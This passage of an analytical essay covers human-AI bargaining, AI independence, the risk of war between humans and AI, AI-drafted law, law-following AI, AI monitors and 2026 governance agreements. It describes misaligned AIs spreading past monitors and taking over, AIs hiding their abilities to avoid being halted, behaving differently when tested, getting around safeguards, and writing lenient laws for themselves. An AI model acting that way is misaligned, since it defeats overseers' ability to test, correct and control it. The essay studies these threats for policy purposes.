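This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would attack humans as rivals, but it is less reassuring about an AI that wants what humans have. Hunter-gatherers have lost most of the world's land mainly because other people wanted it, not because those people saw hunter-gatherers as a threat.

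### How much must the AI still need?

The hopeful arguments about trade all depend on the AI needing humans to some extent, and their critics assume that it will stop needing them. Mohseni calculates how much need would be enough for *mutualism*, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The test is whether an AI with no concern for humans would accept an arrangement that left humans better off than they were before AI existed.

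The model has one unit of resources. Humans get a share $x$, and the AI gets the rest. The value of that share to humans is

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, $s$ is 4, and a share of 0.25 gives humans the same payoff as before. Mohseni calls this share $x_h$. With this formula it equals $1/s$, so it gets smaller as technology improves.

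A second share, $\bar{x}$, is what it takes to keep human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less than this, the AI produces only a fraction $\theta$ of what it otherwise could from the same resources. Mohseni calls $\theta$ the AI's *independence*, which ranges from 0, where it can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

Suppose that the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and full human help. Without that help, it would produce $100\theta$. If it gives humans a share $x$ that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces $100(1-x)$. It gains from the arrangement only if

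$$1 - x > \theta, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1 - \theta.$$

The share has to be more than $x_h$ to make humans better off, and at least $\bar{x}$ to keep them working. Some share can satisfy both sides only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

If humans need 25 percent of the resources to be as well off as before and 10 percent to keep working, the limit on the AI's independence is 0.75. An AI with an independence of 0.6 could produce 60 percent of the total alone, so it could give humans up to 40 percent and still gain. Humans need only 25 percent. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would give up no more than 20 percent, so no agreement could restore what humans had.

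The AI's raw capability does not affect this condition. An AI a thousand times more capable would produce a thousand times as much both with and without human help. A more capable AI is a greater danger here only if it is also more independent of humans.

Competition among AIs, which helps humans in Thompson's model, can raise the human share only up to the same limit. If several AIs want to work with the same people, they will bid against each other, but none will offer more than $1-\theta$. That limit is 40 percent when independence ($\theta$) is 0.6, and almost zero when $\theta$ is close to 1.

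### Bargaining and the power to do damage

Even below the limit, humans may not get a good deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would get by refusing, whichever is more. In the example, it would offer a share of 0.1, which is worth about 0.33 to humans, compared with 0.63 before AI. If refusing would leave them with half of what they used to have, about 0.32, they would accept. Both sides would be better off than with no agreement, but humans would still be much poorer than before the AI arrived.

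This can happen because a party's outside option is what it would get without a deal, which can be worse than what it had before the other party came along. A country threatened with a blockade may gain by signing a treaty that still leaves it worse off than if it had never met the country making the threat. Salib and Goldstein mostly compare peace with war, so their argument can hold for that comparison without ruling out this outcome.

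Humans might also be able to hurt the AI if bargaining failed. Let $\gamma$ be the output it would lose in that case, as a fraction of everything it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them better off than before only if

$$x_h < (1 - \theta) + \gamma.$$

On the right, $1-\theta$ is how much the AI depends on humans, and $\gamma$ is the share of its potential output that they could destroy or withhold. For a fully independent AI, $1-\theta$ is zero, so in the example $\gamma$ has to be more than 0.25. At an independence of 0.9, a $\gamma$ of more than 0.15 would be enough.

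The same amount of damage gives a smaller $\gamma$ as the AI becomes more productive. If humans could destroy 30 units of output, $\gamma$ is 0.3 when the AI can produce 100 units and 0.03 when it can produce 1,000. A relationship based only on this threat would not be a mutualism either, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

The outcome also depends on which humans hold the power. If an AI needs computer chips and several identical groups can supply them, the groups will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A group that controls the whole supply can do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent controls what the AI depends on, and it stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. By the time independence reaches 0.5, everyone else stays better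 off only if the AI cares strongly about them. That gap depends on the assumption that everyone else has a weaker bargaining position and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives them the elite's strength, they don't need the AI to care about them at 0.5.

### When only the AI's goals are left

Once humans can neither supply what the AI needs nor do it enough harm, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff, and $1-\alpha$ the weight it gives to its own output. Let $\kappa$ be its capability, or how much it produces from one unit of resources. Leaving humans the share $x_h$ costs a fully independent AI $\kappa x_h$ in output and gives humans their old payoff of 0.63. It will not do this unless

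$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63}.$$

With an $x_h$ of 0.25, an AI with a capability of 10 needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.8, and one with a capability of 1,000 needs more than 0.997. The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so the upward trend matters more than any single number.

The trend depends on what Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from each extra unit of resources must rise relative to the value humans would get from that unit. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips, for example, would soon have enough. The requirement would also stop rising if the share humans need fell as fast as the AI's capability grew. That seems possible for a while, but people need some land, food and energy however good the technology is.

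Developers would have to maintain this concern for humans, because an AI that gives resources away has less to grow with. Suppose aligned AIs give humans 25 percent of their resources and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch 40 percent of the misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, misaligned AIs lose 20 percent on average. That is less than aligned AIs give away, so the misaligned ones spread. If monitors catch 60 percent, the average loss rises to 30 percent and the misaligned AIs die out.

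If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor, some of them will be misaligned and detection will get worse. In that case, misaligned AIs would take over once they made up more than a sixth of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

A highly capable AI, whether aligned or misaligned, may also hide its ability if it expects humans to halt it once they find out. Humans could not then infer anything about an AI's goals from its underperformance on tests, and the tests would fail when humans most needed them to decide whether to halt it.

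### Must dependence end?

Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. An AI that could do all human work would no longer need human labour, provided it also had robots that could mine the materials, build the chips and run the power stations. Some economists expect new tasks for humans to keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation, in which case $\theta$ might never reach 1.

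Permanent dependence would be enough only if the AI's need for humans exceeded the share that humans need. New technology could help by making that share smaller. If resources became twenty times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 0.05 to be as well off as before. The limit on the AI's independence would then rise from 0.75 to 0.9, set by the 0.1 needed to keep people working. Small but lasting human contributions could therefore sustain a good deal for humans, as long as the AI did not have most of the bargaining power.

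Two cases suggest that long cooperation gives the weaker partner little protection once it has nothing left to offer. Most complex cells rely on mitochondria for energy, but one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply after tractors and cars replaced them. Neither case shows whether AI will stop needing people.

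Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. Without alignment, an arrangement that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8 percent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

The test is also strict, because humans fail it if they end up one percent poorer than before AI, which few people would call a catastrophe. How much they lose depends on what happens when bargaining fails. If the AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what humans have, humans would keep their old standard of living even though the AI had no use for them. Mohseni accepts this version of Barnett's argument. The argument fails if the AI outbids humans for land and energy, which it could do without violence.

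The assumption most relevant to law is that, when $\gamma$ is zero, an AI that refuses to bargain can use all the world's resources, as if nobody else's property rights counted. If a working legal system instead limited a fully independent AI to 70 percent of the resources, the AI would lose 30 percent of its potential output, which is more than the quarter the example requires. Humans could then be better off than before, and Hanson's retirees could live on their property, even though the AI neither needed humans nor cared about them.

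Someone would have to enforce that limit against an AI far more capable than any human government. Mohseni sees two possibilities: another AI might enforce it, in which case humans would depend on that AI's goals, or developers might build the limit into the AI itself, which would be a form of alignment. The law-keeping majority of AIs described on LessWrong would be a version of the first, and it could work without kindness if the AIs feared one another enough. But they would have to keep fearing one another after they had learned to verify each other's promises, and keep counting humans among the parties the law protects.

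## Where does the comparison between powerful states and powerful AI break down?

States usually have a fair idea of how strong their rivals are, because they count one another's ships and soldiers and many have fought each other before. Humans would have much less evidence of how strong a capable AI is. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this uncertainty makes war between humans and AI more likely than war between states, because two sides that disagree about who would win may find no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

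Suppose the two sides contest a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy a fraction $d$ of it. Let $a$ be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, and $h$ humans' estimate of theirs. The AI expects $a(1-d)$ from fighting and humans expect $h(1-d)$, so no division satisfies both when

$$(a + h)(1 - d) > 1.$$

If the AI and humans agree about the odds, the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, $a$, and humans' estimate of theirs, $h$, add up to 1, and the two sides can always find a deal. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, bargaining fails once $a + h$ is more than 1.25, for instance when $a$ is 0.6 and $h$ is 0.7.

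Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds in a war between humans and AI would be hard to judge. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over data and networks, and biological weapons might have no effect on a machine. Engineers also know little about how AI systems arrive at their plans, and the systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

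Uncertainty alone would not cause a war if humans and an AI made the same guesses. But Goldstein expects an AI to analyse evidence differently from humans, and both sides to bluff. He also thinks humans would be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI could be more than a docile tool. Overconfidence seems the most likely of these three problems to fade, because people will have more reason to drop that doubt as models become more capable.

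Goldstein's argument covers AI with roughly human abilities. He sets aside far stronger systems, which he compares to people stepping on anthills, because a party that can win at almost no cost has little reason to bargain. The danger he describes therefore applies to a period when humans could still seriously harm an AI.

### Power that grows in jumps

The commitment problem makes a rising country's promises hard to believe, and Goldstein expects it to be worse with AI. Models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and developers have financial reasons to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI may also do a growing share of the research that improves AI.

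A country that watches a rival catch up over thirty years can look for allies, build up its own forces or reach an understanding. If it has only a few months, it can do little except give in or attack. Goldstein cites cases collected by the political scientist Jack Levy in which a sudden shift in power raised the risk of war. They include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia, and Iraq's nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb a reactor in 1981.

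The tests may cause some of the apparent jumps in AI ability. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, scores can jump while the underlying skill grows steadily. But an attempt to break into a well-defended network also either succeeds or fails, so steady progress could still suddenly change whether the attacker or the defender would win.

Some deals that humans and an AI might want would themselves shift power, such as a right for the AI to improve itself or a switch that lets humans turn it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift power a little. That seems too pessimistic, because a limited right could work like the small concessions in Fearon's later model, though humans might then gradually concede everything.

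### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies at war often observe limits. The United States and China fought in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Let $q$ be the chance that the other side will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice when

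$$0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.5.$$

For mutual restraint to hold, each side has to think the other will probably show restraint. Between states, focal points such as coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians help create that expectation. They work partly because they apply to both sides, so a government can spare its enemy's cities in the hope that its own will be spared. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

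Based on this diagnosis, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games, and research into how AI systems work internally. He would cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI. To create symmetry, he suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists for nuclear war in 1955. Besides the property rights he and Salib propose, Goldstein would give AIs a place in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another.

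Better measurement of each side's power would help humans and an AI agree on who would win a conflict today. But it could also make humans more likely to attack, because it would show them more clearly that the AI was about to overtake them, and a shift that both sides foresee is what makes a declining country attack. The democratic peace may not extend to AIs, because it is a pattern among human states, many of them allies or trading partners.

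The cap addresses the shift in power itself, and here the comparison with states is too pessimistic. Germany in 1914 could not have stopped Russia from growing stronger without a war. Humans supply the chips and electricity for AI, and for now they can decline to train a stronger model without attacking anyone. But several companies and at least two rival governments would all have to decline, and each might fall behind if it stopped alone.

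### Institutions that no longer need people

The strongest restraints on the United States have often come from its own courts and voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such restraints would survive advanced AI. It argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Voting and consumer choice are the visible ways people steer a society, but governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, work and military service.

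A government that wants a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need people to staff the police, and officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did these jobs, governments would lose those reasons to treat people well, even if no laws were repealed. The economy also depends on people. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and those wages pay for much of what consumers buy.

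Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from oil or other outside sources and so depends less on its taxpayers. Rentier states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests good institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped create them. But Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything except the oil money, so it doesn't show how a state that could do without them would behave.

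People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing governments and public opinion. They add that a country that insisted on keeping humans in charge might fall behind its rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may be wrong, because a society in which millions of people were losing their livelihoods might intervene in AI development.

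If the argument is right, great powers would also become harder to restrain. In the earlier notation, the deaths of a country's soldiers are part of $c$, the loss it would suffer from an act without any institution. An automated army lowers $c$, so the same penalty $p$ would prevent fewer wars.

### Who would write the law

Realists say that strong states write the rules. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects something similar of AI. He thinks AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will be subject to law in practice, will use contracts and courts, and will help to write, interpret and enforce the law. Some of this has begun. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters written by ChatGPT, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for national legislation. Anthropic named several Claude models as co-authors of the "constitution" that guides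 Claude's behavior.

An AI that writes laws could write lenient ones for itself. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts loose rules on cryptocurrency so that it can make online payments. He has a related worry about the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs, since some corporations used their own legal standing to bend the law to antisocial ends.

The great powers wrote their veto into Article 27 of the UN Charter, where smaller states could read it and see what they were giving up. Kolt fears that AI could produce laws that change too quickly for people to keep up with, or that rest on reasoning no human can follow. Weaker parties couldn't object to an exemption in such a law if they didn't understand it.

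Even when an AI drafts a law, legislators can reject or amend it before enacting it. But that protection weakens if they also rely on AI to explain the draft and tell them what the existing law is.

Enforcement might change even more. International law has always suffered from too little enforcement, but Kolt thinks AI could provide too much of it within a country, by detecting and punishing even the most minor offences. People would then find it much harder to resist an unjust law or challenge it in court. Whoever controlled the AI would have enormous power, and if humans lost control of it, the AI would have that power.

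### Could developers build in obedience?

Developers can try to train an AI to obey the law before it is strong enough to refuse, whereas nobody designed the United States to keep its treaties. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2025 under the name *law-following AI*, and Kolt uses two theories of law to explain its appeal.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. Such a person obeys only when the expected penalty is large enough. For AI agents, the penalties might include confiscating their assets or shutting them down, but humans might be unable to impose these on a system more capable than they are. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system also treat its rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI that did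 the same would obey even when nobody could punish it, because breaking the law would be worth less to it. This approach lowers $b$ instead of raising $p$.

Many laws refer to human qualities, such as a guilty mind, that may not apply to a machine. Developers could avoid this problem by training AI agents never to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it. California and New York already describe some AI risks in terms of acts that would be illegal for a human. Kolt also reports that in some cases agents break fewer laws when told to comply with them.

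The main objection is that humans may be unable to tell whether an AI is obeying the law or only appearing to. AI models often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and a very capable one might break the law only where nobody could detect it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement from the President of the Republic of Finland that several governments support, reports that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards.

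Training an AI to obey the law is therefore part of the unsolved problem of giving it the right goals. It may be an easier part, because laws are public and courts settle disputes about what they mean, whereas people keep disagreeing about values. But the law was written for humans and has gaps. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines an AI that knows every financial regulation and is told to make the "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find loopholes that people would not notice. An AI that obeyed only its own country's law would also share that country's exemptions from everyone else's rules.

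Developers had not made obeying the law an absolute requirement for AI when Kolt wrote. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution did not list it among its "hard constraints". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a rule could in principle require every AI's constitution to begin with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could require the AI to obey the law.

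### AIs that check one another

Great powers watch each other closely, and AIs might do the same. Developers have used AI systems to test other AI systems for years, and Kolt discusses extending this to check whether very capable agents obey the law. A monitor as capable as the system it watches could detect things humans would miss.

The main objection is that the monitors may share the faults they are looking for. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 percent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.8 percent of the time ($0.2^3$). If they all miss the same violations, the figure stays at 20 percent, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Kolt expects most agents to run on a few underlying models, which would make their mistakes highly correlated.

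Goldstein favours a wide range of AI designs for a related reason: AIs that think very differently would find it harder to act together against humans. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members can't coordinate. Variety would help less if AIs could verify one another's promises, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect they could. Genuine variety probably also requires several leading developers, and the more there are, the harder it is to get them all to accept a limit.

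### The first parties to bind

Agreements about AI have so far imposed duties on governments and companies, which own the data centres and decide what to train. The dispute over whether institutions constrain powerful states therefore applies directly to these agreements, whatever the right comparison for a superintelligent AI is.

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris known as the Paris Call. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The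 companies promised to disclose their models' known risks, keep a means of shutting the models down, and share information about serious incidents.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That is close to a promise to change nothing, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect of an agreement with no means of enforcement. The signatories also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the most important national authority for OpenAI and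 Anthropic is the American government, which did not sign.

Google and Meta had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). By early December American AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise. Google and Meta may have signed in Washington and not in Paris because the American government can do them much more damage than the French government can, which would fit the realist view. But the Accord may also have asked for things they found easier to accept.

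The two strongest states have dealt with each other separately. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's suggestion.

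Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. Institutionalists would agree, but their own model shows how difficult this could be. In the tariff game, a country that cheated got 5 for a year and then 1 a year, compared with 3 a year for complying. A country that secretly crossed a limit on AI might gain a lead that it kept after its rival found out. If it then got 4 a year, it would do better by cheating in every year, and would break the agreement however patient it was. Monitoring would have to detect preparations to cross the limit in time to stop them.

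Companies face the same temptation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal is close to Goldstein's cap. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but objects that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. He wants a global agreement, and is encouraged that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation explains that record at least as well as any treaty does, and a company that breaks a capability limit faces no comparable retaliation.

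The oil tanker rules are a more useful precedent, because inspectors could check a ship's equipment far more easily than its crew's conduct. A very large data centre is hard to hide, so governments could count chips more easily than they could judge what a rival's models can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit on chips would have to become stricter every year or two, and the United States and China would have to agree to each change.
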